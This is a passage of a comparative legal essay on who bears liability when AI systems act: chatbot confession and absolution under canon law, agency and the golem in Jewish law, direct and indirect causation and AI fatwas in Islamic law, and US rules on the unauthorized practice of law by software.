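Most users would not be liable. Someone who sincerely confessed to Father Justin was mistaken but not at fault. Someone who coaxed it into absolving him, to see whether it would, played the part of the penitent. Canon 1379 §5 punishes people who pretend to administer a sacrament, so it fits him badly, though a strict accuser might argue that he simulated the sacrament himself, using the chatbot as his instrument. If he published the result to mock confession, canon 1368, which covers published contempt for religion, would be the more natural charge. A fourteen-year-old would be exempt from penalty because of his age.

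Canon 1330 also bears on how developers test these systems, because an offence that consists in a declaration isn't complete if nobody perceives the declaration. An engineer might run ten thousand automated prompts overnight to find out how often a chatbot absolves people. If a program counts the absolutions and no human reads them, nobody has perceived a declaration. The engineer is also trying to prevent simulated absolution, which canon law forbids.

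### The transcript

The most awkward fact in the case may be that Father Justin's users could download a transcript of their conversation. Canon 1386 §3 punishes "any person" who uses "any technical device" to record a confession, and it expressly includes simulated confessions. Read literally, this wording fits a saved transcript of a simulated confession to Father Justin quite well.

The history of the phrase supports a narrower reading. In 1973 the Vatican's doctrinal office condemned the recording of confessions after Italian journalists had posed as penitents, taped what priests told them and published it as a book. The priests in those cases were real, but Father Justin was not a priest, though the penitent may have been sincere. The canon refers to what "the priest" or "the penitent" said, so a strict reader could argue that it requires a real priest.

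But the canon also protects penitents, and a sincere user who has typed out an affair or a theft has the same interest in secrecy as someone confessing to a priest. The better reading is probably that a false confessional counts as "simulated", because excluding it would leave out the kind of simulation that harms penitents most. The question is unsettled, however, and canon 18's rule of strict interpretation favours the accused.

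Whether a transcript is a recording is also arguable. A tape preserves speech that would otherwise be lost, but a typed conversation is text from the start, and any chat service has to store it at least briefly to reply. A feature that saves the text and provides it as a file does more than replying requires.

The state of mind is different here too. Catholic Answers doesn't seem to have planned the absolutions, but someone there did plan the download button. That person meant to keep conversations but didn't know that some would be confessions, and an offender would presumably have to know that confessions were being kept. After the first complaints, the group did know. A user who posted screenshots of his own fake confession might be more exposed than the group, since he knew what he was posting and the canon also covers anyone who "divulges it through the means of social communication".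 But a sensible judge wouldn't punish him for warning other Catholics about the chatbot.

A priest could incur excommunication by asking a chatbot for help with a confession. If he types a parishioner's name and sins into it to ask what penance to give her, he reveals both to a technology company. Under canon 1386 §1, a confessor who directly violates the seal of confession is automatically excommunicated, and only the Holy See can lift the penalty. The absolution he then gives her is still valid, because he is a priest and speaks the words himself.

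### Lucerne and SanTO

In autumn 2024, St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, and researchers from a local university put a screen in the chapel's confessional where visitors could talk to an animated Jesus. They told visitors that the installation, called *Deus in Machina*, was for conversation and not for confession, and warned them not to disclose personal information.

Neither part of canon 1379 seems to apply. The installation offered no absolution, and hearing a confession is an offence only if the confession is "sacramental", which a conversation is not if its hosts have said so. This argument depends heavily on the hosts' notice, because everything else about a confessional invites people to confess. Press reports at the time said that the project had anonymously transcribed more than 900 conversations. If the chapel had advertised the booth as a place to confess, each of those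 transcripts would have raised the same question under canon 1386 §3 as Father Justin's transcripts did.

SanTO (Sanctified Theomorphic Operator) is a small 3D-printed robot made to look like the statue of a saint in a niche. A user lights an electronic candle and can then ask for prayers, Bible passages, lives of the saints or papal homilies. When Gabriele Trovato and his colleagues built it in 2017, it drew only on a local database. In November 2023, for an exhibition in Milan, they connected it to one of OpenAI's language models, which now answers when the database has nothing suitable.

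Falletti and Trovato (2025), in *Diritto canonico e machine learning*, go through the robot's functions one at a time. They see no difficulty in its reciting approved prayers, and they have doubts about its composing new ones. It can't give blessings, which canon 1169 reserves to clergy, and it can't celebrate Mass. On confession they conclude that canon 1379 seems not to apply, because SanTO gives religious advice and its makers haven't programmed it to absolve. (They quote the penalty as excommunication, but in the official text it is an interdict.)

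Falletti and Trovato's conclusion is probably right for a charge of malice, but their reason is weak. Canon 1379 §1 punishes hearing a confession as well as attempting absolution, so it isn't enough that the robot never absolves. What makers program a robot to do is also a poor guide to what it will do once it runs on a language model. Catholic Answers presumably didn't program Father Justin to absolve anyone either. Falletti and Trovato themselves point out elsewhere in the article that nobody can filter or assess the model's answers in advance. Trovato also helped create the robot, so he isn't a neutral judge of it.

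They propose building a language model for the purpose, so that its makers could control the sources. Otherwise a bishop would struggle to supervise such a robot, because the company that owns the model could refuse to show him its training data. They argue that in any case he can authorise or forbid SanTO's use only in church activities, and that a state school or a secular cultural association wouldn't need his permission.

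### Organisations and outsiders

Under present canon law, Catholic Answers, the organisation usually blamed for Father Justin, is the one party that almost certainly can't have committed an offence. This is fairly new. *La responsabilidad penal de las personas jurídicas en el CIC de 1917* (Zalbidea, 2021) shows that the 1917 Code expressly recognised that a community or college could commit an offence. The authorities could put the individuals under interdict, or the community as a body, or both. A community under interdict couldn't exercise its spiritual rights, but members who had done nothing wrong could still receive the sacraments. Only excommunication applied solely to individuals.

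The experts who began to revise the penal law in 1966 disagreed about collective penalties. One of them, William O'Connell, saw no reason why a community shouldn't lose its rights as a penalty, and thought the Church's long practice showed that it could. Others wanted to remove both local and collective penalties. A July 1967 draft left out collective penalties because, according to a 1969 report, they take great goods away from innocent people and seldom work well. The report also noted that bodies could still lose rights by means outside penal law. The 1983 Code followed the drafts, and the 2021 revision didn't bring the old rule back.

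López Segovia (2024), in *Nuevos ámbitos jurídicos del derecho canónico*, instead traces the principle that a legal person cannot commit an offence to Pope Innocent IV, who forbade the excommunication of whole groups in the thirteenth century, when bishops were excommunicating cities and universities. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Innocent's ban concerned excommunication, and the 1917 Code kept it while allowing interdicts on communities.

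Another canonist, Mario Ferrante, whose argument Zalbidea calls brave, thinks two current canons could apply to organisations. Canon 1399 allows punishment for a grave external violation of divine or canon law, even one that no other canon makes an offence, when there is an urgent need to prevent or repair scandal. Canon 1378 §2 punishes harmful negligence in exercising a church power, office or function. Neither canon mentions organisations, and canon 1321's requirement of malice or culpability fits human beings much better. A judge cannot fill the gap by analogy, because canon 19, which López Segovia quotes, rules out analogy in penal cases. Catholic Answers, as a civil non-profit, may not even count as a legal person in canon law.

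Canon 1378 §2 provides for punishing someone who negligently performs an act of church office and harms others. A parish priest who puts a confession chatbot on the parish website without testing it has arguably committed this offense if it absolves forty people. The canon doesn't apply to a programmer who makes the same mistake, because she holds no church office, so a careless deployer's liability may depend on whether he or she belongs to the hierarchy.

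Canon 11 further narrows who can be punished, because it limits merely ecclesiastical laws to people baptised in the Catholic Church or received into it. If a Lutheran, an atheist and a lapsed Catholic together build an app that sells absolution, only the lapsed Catholic can incur a canonical penalty, and being barred from the sacraments would probably matter little to him. A bishop can warn Catholics not to use the app. To do more, he would have to rely on civil law against fraud or, in a few places such as Alabama, against posing as clergy.

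Secular law may also reach organisations that canon law no longer punishes. López Segovia describes reforms to Spain's criminal code, mainly in 2010 and 2015, that made legal persons criminally liable for a list of offences unless they can show they had proper prevention systems. These reforms also apply to Catholic bodies. Vatican City, which has its own state laws separate from the Code of Canon Law, has allowed administrative sanctions since 2013 against legal persons that benefit from crimes.

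### Responsibility without a penalty

The Church's recent teaching on AI spreads responsibility much more widely than its penal law does. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, says that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents. According to Falletti and Trovato, the note holds everyone involved with an AI system morally responsible, including developers, owners, operators, regulators and end users. By that standard, the people behind Father Justin were morally responsible for what it did, although probably no canon punishes them.

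Falletti and Trovato find this unsatisfying. They argue that responsibility in Western legal tradition needs binding rules and sanctions, and that without them decision-makers and programmers could use the software to avoid unwelcome consequences. This worry is fair about compensation but seems less convincing about blame, since people often accept that they were at fault, and apologise or resign, when no court could have made them.

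*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, helps to explain why the Church would gain nothing from holding a machine guilty. *Inteligencia artificial y potestas regiminis* (Ramos-Zaga, 2026) draws on two passages. In the first, Leo contrasts an AI system's statistical adaptation with human growth through decisions, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity. In the second, he observes that an error in an algorithm is something to correct, whereas in a person it can be the beginning of a deep change. The purposes of canonical penalties include "the reform of the offender" and the repair of scandal, and the Church must lift an excommunication or interdict once the offender has truly repented and has repaired the harm or seriously promised to. Engineers can retrain a chatbot to stop absolving people, but this does not mean that the chatbot has repented.

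Ramos-Zaga applies similar reasoning to the power of governance, the authority by which bishops and church judges issue decrees and decide cases. He argues that if a judge in a marriage tribunal lets software decide whether a marriage was null and signs the result, the judgment is invalid under canon 124 because it lacks an essential element, the judge's own deliberation. He compares it to a wedding at which one spouse only pretends to consent, which looks regular from outside but is void. If he is right, this would do more damage than a chatbot's absolution. A penitent can find out that Father Justin was software, but a couple may remarry relying on a judgment that a real judge signed, with no sign that software decided the case.

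Ramos-Zaga is inconsistent about the burden of proof, placing it at one point on whoever defends the judgment and at another on whoever attacks it. The second view fits better with the Code's presumption that an outwardly regular act is valid, and it would leave most such judgments standing, since a judge's reliance on software is hard to prove. Ramos-Zaga also invokes Innocent IV, reasoning that if a medieval corporation had no soul and couldn't bear moral responsibility, an algorithm is even less able to bear it. That supports his view that software can't judge, but as an argument about liability it fits poorly with the history that Zalbidea records, in which the Church put soulless corporations under interdict until 1983. Corporations could be punished in that way because they had spiritual rights to lose, which software doesn't have.

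Ramos-Zaga discusses who is responsible for the judgment by citing Vatican City's December 2024 decree on AI, though only as an analogy, because the decree doesn't apply to the Church at large. The decree leaves the human solely responsible for administrative acts in which AI has played a part, and it reserves interpreting the law, weighing the evidence and making the decision to the judge. Blind trust in the software doesn't excuse an official.

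A bishop could make such a rule for chatbots in his own diocese without waiting for Rome. López Segovia notes that the Code doesn't regulate digital platforms, and expects that the Church will eventually adopt at least some protocols for them, partly to stop fraudulent projects from being passed off as Catholic. The Polish bishops issued a decree in 2023 on how clergy and some lay people appear in the media. Canon 1315 lets a lower legislator, such as a diocesan bishop, attach penalties to his own laws, and canon 1321 allows punishment for carelessness where a law provides for it. A diocese could therefore make it an offence for a Catholic to put a chatbot priest online without first checking that it refuses to hear confessions. This would make a Catholic developer in that diocese liable for negligence, but not a non-Catholic company in another country.

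## Acting through another in Jewish and Islamic law

Canon law has no explicit rule for a person who commits an offence through an instrument that cannot be blamed. Jewish and Islamic jurists examined that problem in detail centuries ago, in cases where the instrument was a servant, child, animal or fire rather than software. They disagreed, and some of their answers leave the victim with no claim in court.

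### No agent for wrongdoing

Jewish law, or halakha, broadly allows people to act through agents. A man can betroth a wife through an agent, and one person can slaughter the Passover lamb for a whole group. The Talmud, the compilation of rabbinic law and debate, derives from the rule about the lamb the principle that a person's agent counts as the person himself. *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) sets out these rules and applies them to AI. It is a formal ruling that the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved by 18 votes to none, but Orthodox rabbis don't treat that committee as an authority.

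For religious acts, the agent normally has to share the sender's obligation. A Jewish farmer can't appoint a non-Jew to set aside his tithes, because the commandment to tithe doesn't bind non-Jews. But an unqualified carrier can transport the items a religious act requires. The Talmud discusses someone who sends food by elephant or monkey to the spot where it will extend his Sabbath walking limit. This works if he watches the animal and a qualified person receives the food there. Nevins concludes that a robot may fetch a prayer shawl, but that a person bound by the commandment must perform the ritual.

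In Jewish law, agency does not extend to wrongdoing. If Simon takes an ox from Levi's barn because Reuben told him to, Simon is the thief. The Talmud's reason, translated in Sefaria's *SBHC Summer Kollel*, is a question: when the master and the student say different things, whom should one obey? God is the master here, so Simon should have ignored Reuben. Reuben sinned by leading Simon into the theft, but a court will not treat Reuben as the thief.

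This reasoning assumes an agent who knows the rule and could have followed it.

### The courtyard that steals

The Talmud tests that assumption in tractate Bava Metzia (10b). The Bible makes a thief pay double if the stolen animal is found in his "hand", and the rabbis extend this to his courtyard, as when a neighbour's sheep wanders in and he shuts the gate to keep it. Some rabbis held that a courtyard acquires things for its owner as his agent. But then the courtyard would be an agent for theft, and under the rule there can be no such agent.

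The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* translates two rabbis' answers to the objection. Ravina says that the rule against agency for wrongdoing applies only when the agent is himself subject to liability. Rav Sama says that it applies only when the agent can choose whether to carry out the task. A courtyard is not subject to liability and cannot choose, so its owner is liable under either answer.

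The two tests give different results when an agent is free to refuse but has no duty to. Jewish law forbids a priest to marry a divorced woman but allows an ordinary Israelite to. If a priest sends an Israelite to betroth a divorcée for him, Ravina holds the priest liable because the prohibition doesn't bind the Israelite. Rav Sama doesn't, because the Israelite could have said no. Nevins says the passage ultimately reconciles the two positions, but the text gives opposite results for this case. Moses Isserles, whose sixteenth-century glosses to the standard code of Jewish law guide most Ashkenazi Jews, sided with Ravina.

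Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to log in to a rival's bank account with a stolen password and transfer $5,000 to the shopkeeper's. The commandments don't bind software, so under Ravina's test the shopkeeper is the thief. Nevins reaches the same result under both tests, because the machines of 2019 could neither have obligations nor refuse orders.

Rav Sama's test is harder to apply now because AI models often refuse requests. The essayist latinum argues in *The Long Hand* that this changes nothing, since nobody can recognise a model's refusal as a moral judgment, so responsibility returns to the sender. That is a fair reading of a rule about what the agent *wants*, but it depends on the disputed question of whether software has wants. The alternative is unattractive because, if the agent's ability to refuse released the shopkeeper, the rival could claim only against a program with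 no money. Ravina's test avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent.

The Tosafot, medieval glosses printed beside the Talmud, add a case that English lawyers would call innocent agency. A thief tells a man to collect an ox from a certain house, falsely claiming to own it. The man could have refused, but he doesn't know that the ox belongs to someone else, so the Tosafot treat him like the courtyard and hold the thief liable. The same would presumably apply to a shopkeeper who told his AI agent that the rival's account was his own.

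Ravina's exception may not extend to every kind of wrong. A lecture on Mikyab, the website of the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, cites a later commentary, the *Netivot*, on why telling a non-Jew to cook on the Sabbath isn't a biblical offence, even though the Sabbath doesn't bind him. According to the *Netivot*, the sender is liable only where the wrong is done in relation to a Jew whom the commandment binds, and a non-Jew's cooking is no transgression at all. Nevins likewise puts asking a machine to work on the Sabbath under a milder rabbinic ban, which need or illness can override.

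Ravina's test leaves open who the sender is. Nevins lists the designer, manufacturer, seller and user, and would hold liable whoever is most responsible for the particular act, or several of them together. The Talmud's courtyard case doesn't settle the question, because a courtyard has one owner and no manufacturer.

### Fire in the hands of a child

The Mishnah, the older rabbinic code on which the Talmud comments, seems to contradict Ravina. According to Bava Kamma 6:4, in Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma*, a person who causes a fire through a deaf person, a mentally incompetent person or a minor is "exempt from human law but liable under the law of heaven". (Modern rabbis have revised the ancient assumption that deaf people lack legal capacity.) If the sender used a competent adult, the adult is liable. Under this rule, when the intermediary can't be blamed, no court will make anybody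 pay, and the sender owes the money only as a matter of conscience.

By Ravina's reasoning the sender should have been liable, because a child isn't liable. The Tosafot reply that children and the others on the list can't be agents at all. The Ritva, a Spanish commentator of the early fourteenth century, replies that the sender in the Mishnah never told the child to burn anything and only handed him the fire. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Setting a Fire Loose; Fanning a Fire Together with the Wind* points out that the Ritva's answer has the drawback of making the two halves of the Mishnah describe different situations, since the competent adult must have been told to burn something and the child must not have been.

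The Ritva's distinction is still the more useful one for AI, because most people whose AI agents cause harm ordered something harmless. They are closer to the man who hands a child a burning stick than to the shopkeeper who ordered a theft.

Two rabbis of the Talmud disagree about when a man who gives fire to a child is exempt from paying for the damage. Resh Lakish exempts him if he handed over a glowing coal, which would have gone out if the child hadn't fanned it, but not if he handed over a flame. Rabbi Yohanan exempts him even for a flame, unless he also supplied the tinder and shavings. By analogy, a company that lets an AI agent read its customers' bank balances is like the man who hands over a coal, and one that lets the agent make transfers is like the man who hands over a flame. Resh Lakish would make the second company pay for a misdirected transfer.

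Rabbi Yohanan might not hold the sender of an AI agent liable, but that depends on whether the agent is more like a child or an ox. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains, from a comment by Rashi, that even a person without understanding acts for himself rather than as someone else's tool, so his handling of the flame breaks the link between the sender and the damage. An ox doesn't break that link. Someone who hands his ox to a child still pays for what the ox tramples, because he has failed to guard his property.

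Rabbinic writers disagree about what AI should be compared to. Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* considers an ox, a pit, a fire and a human servant, and the choice affects what the owner must pay for. Someone responsible for a pit doesn't pay for damaged equipment, and someone responsible for a fire doesn't pay for hidden goods, which might include financial records. A master doesn't pay for damage by his servant, since a resentful servant could otherwise bankrupt him. Meir Auerbach, a nineteenth-century authority, thought that the Bible makes the master pay and that the rabbis later exempted him to prevent this. Avraham Karelitz, who died in 1953, thought that the master was never liable. If AI resembles a servant, its owner would probably have to pay under Auerbach's view but not under Karelitz's.

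Nevins also describes work on self-driving cars by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka. They rely on a distinction drawn by Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century scholar, between an ox under the yoke, which is a tool in the farmer's hand, and a laden donkey, which walks of its own accord while its driver urges it on. A self-driving car is more like the donkey, so they conclude that its passenger shouldn't be held responsible for a freak accident. This reasoning is hard to extend to the company that built the car, because the company's role goes beyond a passenger's.

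A 2026 essay in Public Discourse is too confident in arguing, from the Talmud's law of fire and the legend of the golem, that whoever sets an automaton in motion is morally and legally responsible for everything it does. The essay mentions that a competent adult's free choice breaks the chain of responsibility to the sender, but omits the other half of the same Mishnah, which exempts the sender from liability in human courts when he acts through a child. The claim of moral responsibility is much better supported than the claim of legal responsibility.

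### The golem and the quorum

A golem is a human figure that a holy person makes out of earth and brings to life. In the Talmud, Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Around 1700 Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi whose ancestor Elijah of Chelm had supposedly made a golem, asked whether a golem could be one of the ten men that Jewish communal prayer requires. The question is one of validity, since a congregation without ten can't recite certain prayers.

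Ashkenazi took seriously the argument that a golem could count towards a quorum. The Talmud says that whoever raises an orphan is treated as its parent, and that the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, so a rabbi's golem might count as a child of Israel. Ashkenazi decided against counting it because Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's creation. He read Genesis as protecting only people formed inside another person, so he did not consider Zeira a murderer. But he reasoned that if the creature could have completed a quorum, it would have had some use, and Zeira wouldn't have destroyed it.

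Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden thought it more obvious that a golem can't complete a quorum. He argued that deaf-mutes and children can't either, though they are certainly people, and that a golem has even less understanding than they do. He considered it a beast in human shape and compared sending it on an errand to training a dog to fetch. Public Discourse explains Ashkenazi's ruling by the golem's incapacity for moral obligation, but Ashkenazi's responsum (a written answer to a legal question) doesn't make that argument.

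Only one of the two men's reasons still applies to AI. A chatbot would have answered Rabbi Zeira fluently, so silence no longer distinguishes an artificial man from a human one, but birth still does. Nevins thinks relying on birth alone is reductive and says that a commandment requires capacities such as compassion, gratitude and reverence. Emden reports that Elijah's golem scratched Elijah's face as he was destroying it, but none of the three says who is responsible for a golem's misdeeds.

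### Rulings from a machine

For most observant Jews, the practical question is whether to trust an AI's answer about what they may eat or do. In *AI for Halacha*, a reply to a reader, the Orthodox rabbi Mann (2026) distinguishes information from a *psak*, a ruling on a new or difficult case. People have always been able to rely on a knowledgeable friend for information, and in future they may be able to rely on AI. Mann argues that a ruling needs human scholars because Deuteronomy assigns hard cases to them and the Talmud ranks their judgment above even a sign from heaven.

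Mann also thinks current systems are unreliable. He asked three models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right wherever there is one correct answer, but they differed where authorities disagree. He concludes that laypeople who get religious information this way are usually being "highly irresponsible". Seven foods is a very small sample, and this part of his case, unlike his argument from Deuteronomy, will weaken as the models improve.

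Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023) presents a related argument by Rabbi Gil Student, that issuing a ruling fulfils a divine command and creates a new religious reality for the person who asked. A computer can look up past rulings but can't perform an act of devotion. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* argues that if a learned non-Jew can't issue rulings, software surely can't either, but it concedes that it has no text disqualifying the non-Jew. Raskin's *AI Paskening Halacha* gives the more practical reason that a rabbi has to know the questioner's circumstances and level of observance, and notes that rabbis have long been reluctant to answer some questions even by phone.

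Michael Abraham rejects most of this. On Mikyab, he disputes fellow Israeli rabbi Yaakov Ariel's claim that only a human intellect can decide halakha. He argues that formal authority mattered for the ancient courts, but that a ruling today depends mainly on knowledge. He thinks the rabbi should lay out the options and the drawbacks of each, and the questioner should choose. On that view, a good enough machine could do the rabbi's job. Abraham is in the minority among the writers discussed here, and Mann describes his own position as the broad consensus of rabbis in his Orthodox communities.

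Liability for a wrong answer is less settled. Bais HaVaad, an institute for Jewish business law, considers the case of someone who causes a loss by passing on unchecked AI output. Jewish law holds a person liable for a loss caused by his lie, but his liability is less clear if he believed what he said and was careless. Another article in Jewish Vues suggests that ChatGPT's owner would owe nothing if the chatbot gave away the recipe for Coca-Cola, because the damage is indirect. It adds that courts do enforce payment for one kind of indirect damage, and that commentators have offered at least eight ways of telling the two kinds apart.

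### Direct actors and causers in Islamic law

Islamic jurists also separate direct from indirect harm, and they express this distinction in a few short maxims. The best-known version is in the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code issued between 1869 and 1876 and based on the Hanafi school of Sunni law. The *mubashir* is the person whose own act does the damage, and the *mutasabbib* brings it about through something else.

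Under article 90, when harm involves both a direct actor and a causer, only the direct actor is liable. If one man digs a well in a public road and another throws a neighbour's animal into it, the second man pays. Article 91 excludes liability for an act that the law permits, such as digging a well on one's own land. Under article 92 a direct actor pays even if he meant no harm, but under article 93 a causer pays only if he acted "intentionally". Article 94 denies compensation for harm that an animal does of its own accord.

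In a hypothetical case, a cold store keeps $3,000 worth of beef for a family's wedding. A worker learns that a woman slaughtered the animal, and he asks a mosque's chatbot whether the meat is lawful. The chatbot wrongly says the meat is forbidden, so he throws it out. He is the direct actor, so he owes the $3,000 under article 92, even though he acted in good faith. Article 91 doesn't protect him, because he had no right to destroy the family's food. The mosque is at most a causer, so article 90 frees it from liability.

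Now suppose that an AI agent runs the cold store, draws the same wrong conclusion and switches off the freezer. No human has directly destroyed anything. The Majalla does make a small child pay for what he breaks, out of his own property, so a direct actor needn't be blameworthy. But he has to be able to own property and owe debts, and software can't. Article 90 therefore has nobody to point to, and the family has to treat the owner of the cold store as a causer. (It may also have a claim under the storage contract.)

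The result depends on what article 93 means by "intentionally". If the causer must have intended the loss, the family gets nothing. But under article 924 of the same code, liability depends on whether the causer's act was wrongful. A man who digs a well in a public road without permission must pay if an animal falls in, though he presumably didn't intend that. Many modern jurists therefore read article 93 as requiring wrongful conduct. Jordan's civil code of 1976 goes further and makes a causer liable if he acted wrongfully or deliberately, or if his act was of a kind that leads to harm. Giving an untested agent control of the freezers could well meet that standard.

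The owner would prefer article 94, treating the agent as the animal. But article 929 makes an owner pay if he watches his animal do the damage and doesn't stop it, or if neighbours have asked him to tie up a dangerous animal and he hasn't. An owner who had already lost one freezer of meat to the agent would be in much the same position as the owner who had been warned.

### AI and the fatwa

A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question of Islamic law. Unlike a judge's decision, it doesn't bind the person who asked. The scholar is called a mufti, and later writers often repeat the conditions that al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, set for the role. A mufti must be a Muslim, an adult of sound mind whom the law binds, trustworthy, of upright conduct, and skilled in deriving rulings. A slave or a woman can be a mufti. A mute person who can write or make himself understood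 by signs can also be one, so being unable to speak would not have disqualified the golem. A chatbot doesn't meet the conditions, because the law doesn't bind it and it has no conduct that could be called upright.

Official bodies have mostly kept AI in an assisting role. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state fatwa office, devoted its August 2025 international conference to the mufti in the age of artificial intelligence, and the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, has said that AI can help a mufti but can't replace him. In 2023 scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, a private but influential body and Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, decided that Muslims may not take AI's answers to religious questions as guidance to act on. Dubai's Islamic affairs department went further in using AI in 2019, when it launched an automated "Virtual Ifta" service that began with questions about prayer.

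If AI only assists, the mufti who issues the fatwa is responsible for it. Jurists have long disagreed about what he owes for a mistake. Al-Nawawi reports the view of an earlier jurist, Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini, that if someone destroys property relying on a fatwa that turns out to contradict a definitive text, the mufti must pay if he was qualified. An unqualified mufti owes nothing, because the questioner was careless to ask him. The Talmud's rule for people who value coins is the reverse, exempting a true expert who makes a mistake but requiring an amateur to pay. Al-Nawawi doubted al-Isfara'ini's view and suggested either applying the rules on deception or denying liability altogether, since a fatwa forces nobody to act.

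On al-Isfara'ini's view, the cold store worker bears the loss because he consulted something unqualified, and the Majalla leads to the same result for a different reason. This reasoning is much weaker when a government fatwa office runs the chatbot. A person who asks the state's muftis and gets an answer from a machine has not obviously been careless, and al-Isfara'ini's reason for excusing the unqualified adviser would then no longer apply.

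## What counts as practising law

Al-Isfara'ini excused an unqualified adviser because the questioner had been careless in asking him. American law instead punishes the unlicensed person who gives legal advice, not the person who asked for it. Every American state forbids the unauthorized practice of law, but the states have never agreed on what counts as practising law. The disagreement matters now that chatbots will draft a lawsuit for anyone who asks.

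### The usual tests

Courts usually look at whether somebody represented another person in court, drafted a legal document for them, or applied the law to their particular facts. The third test is the hardest to apply. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice her landlord has to give. Telling her that the law requires thirty days is general information, but telling her that her notice is void because he gave only twenty-two applies the law to her facts. Writing her answer to the court would also be drafting a legal document.

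Some definitions of practising law are much wider than others. The 1933 Illinois definition, which Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI, covers court papers, property transfers, "legal instruments of all kinds" and, in general, all advice to clients connected with the law. Michigan's supreme court long thought that nobody could write a lasting definition, because legal practice changes with business and society. It changed its mind in *Paul Dressel v Ameribank* (2003) and held that people practise law when they help others with matters that need legal discretion and profound legal knowledge. The court decided that filling in standard mortgage documents, for which a bank had charged its customers, took no such knowledge. The same work easily fits the Illinois definition. Spahn, who writes on legal ethics, reports that Virginia's state bar decided in 1994 that a non-lawyer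 could advise a company on the law and call herself its "general counsel".

Enforcement also varies by jurisdiction. In Texas, the state supreme court appoints an Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, which investigates through regional subcommittees and can ask a court for an injunction, according to *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), a House Research Organization analysis for state legislators. Posing as a lawyer is a separate crime there. In Illinois, an unlicensed practitioner is guilty of contempt of court. Federal courts have inherent power to discipline nonlawyers who practise before them.

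These rules are more recent than they may seem. According to the Michigan court in *Dressel v. Ameribank*, regulation of the legal profession receded between the Revolution and the Civil War. Kalish mentions an 1842 New Hampshire law that let any citizen over 21 practise, and Indiana's 1851 constitution, which gave every voter the same right. Illinois was stricter, and its court in *Robb v. Smith* was worried about an unlicensed agent standing in for a litigant. By the end of the century, lawyers also faced corporations that did legal work outside the courtroom without lawyers. In response, Illinois passed the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act in 1917, which bars companies from providing legal services to customers. Its older Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise without a licence, remained in force.

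### Software before chatbots

More than twenty years before ChatGPT, courts began deciding whether software sellers were practising law, and none of them treated the program itself as the offender.

In the 1990s, Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and turned their answers into wills, leases and other documents. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas ruled that selling it was unauthorized practice and banned it from Texas. He followed a 1992 Texas appeals court decision that a non-lawyer had practised law merely by writing a self-help manual on wills. New York's highest court had ruled the other way in 1967 on *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms, because its author had no relationship of trust with any particular reader.

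The Texas ban lasted only a few months. The legislature changed the definition of practising law to exclude designing or selling software that "clearly and conspicuously" stated it was no substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit then threw out the injunction in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), without deciding whether Parsons had practised law. TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases* lists the exemption as current law.

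Opponents of the change had warned about "cyber lawyers", programs that would weigh a customer's facts and give an opinion on them. They also said that a person harmed by a bad program, unlike the client of a bad lawyer, would have nowhere to complain. Supporters replied, according to the House Research Organization, that nobody had documented a single consumer complaint about self-help materials. Defects in a will, however, usually go unnoticed until the customer has died. Because legislators had heard the warnings about cyber lawyers when they passed the exemption, it would be hard to argue that a chatbot falls outside it. Whether a chatbot company qualifies would depend mostly on its labelling. A disclaimer on every legal answer probably counts as conspicuous, but one deep in the terms of use probably doesn't.

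The federal appeals court for the western states took a stricter view in *In re Reynoso* (2007). A man filing for bankruptcy had paid about $200 to use a website that turned his answers into a petition. The software chose where to list his debts, selected the property he could keep from his creditors and supplied legal citations. The company argued that it only licensed a program and that the customer had prepared the petition himself. The court held that the company had practised law, partly because the site boasted of its expertise and partly because the service amounted to "personalized — albeit automated — counsel".

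LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, faced a similar argument in Missouri. Schindler, in a 2013 law-review comment, describes the class actions that private attorneys brought against the company despite its comprehensive disclaimer. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers wanted their fees back. The judge distinguished a blank form, which the customer fills in, from LegalZoom's service, which produces a document from the customer's answers to questions. She saw little difference between this service and a lawyer who interviews a client and then drafts a document. She reasoned that a computer could prepare such a document only because a human had programmed it with Missouri law. She refused to dismiss the main claims, and the case settled before trial without a final judgment.

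The Missouri judge traced the machine's work back to a human, but a remark in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015) seems to go the other way. David Lola, a lawyer who reviewed documents for $25 an hour, sued for overtime, which federal law denies to people who are practising law. He said he had only matched documents against search terms and sorted them into categories set by someone else. The appeals court let his case proceed, noting that both sides agreed that someone who does work a machine could do entirely is not practising law.

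The sensible reading of the court's statement is that work without legal judgment isn't legal practice, whoever does it. The court was discussing clerical sorting, and it relied on a concession by the parties about the technology of 2015. Taken literally, the statement would mean that work stops being legal practice once a machine can do it. That would solve OpenAI's problem, but it would also mean that drafting a motion stopped being legal practice a few years ago, and that an unlicensed human could presumably draft one too.

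Germany's highest civil court decided the closest foreign case in September 2021. Hamburg's bar association had sued the publisher Wolters Kluwer over Smartlaw, a program that asks the customer a series of questions and assembles a contract from stock clauses. German law restricts services in another person's specific affairs if they require a legal examination of the individual case. The court held that the publisher produced the document and did not merely supply software, but that it was not acting in the customer's specific affairs. Like a handbook of forms, the program covered typical situations and did not take into account the customer's particular circumstances, and the customer did not expect anyone to examine his case.

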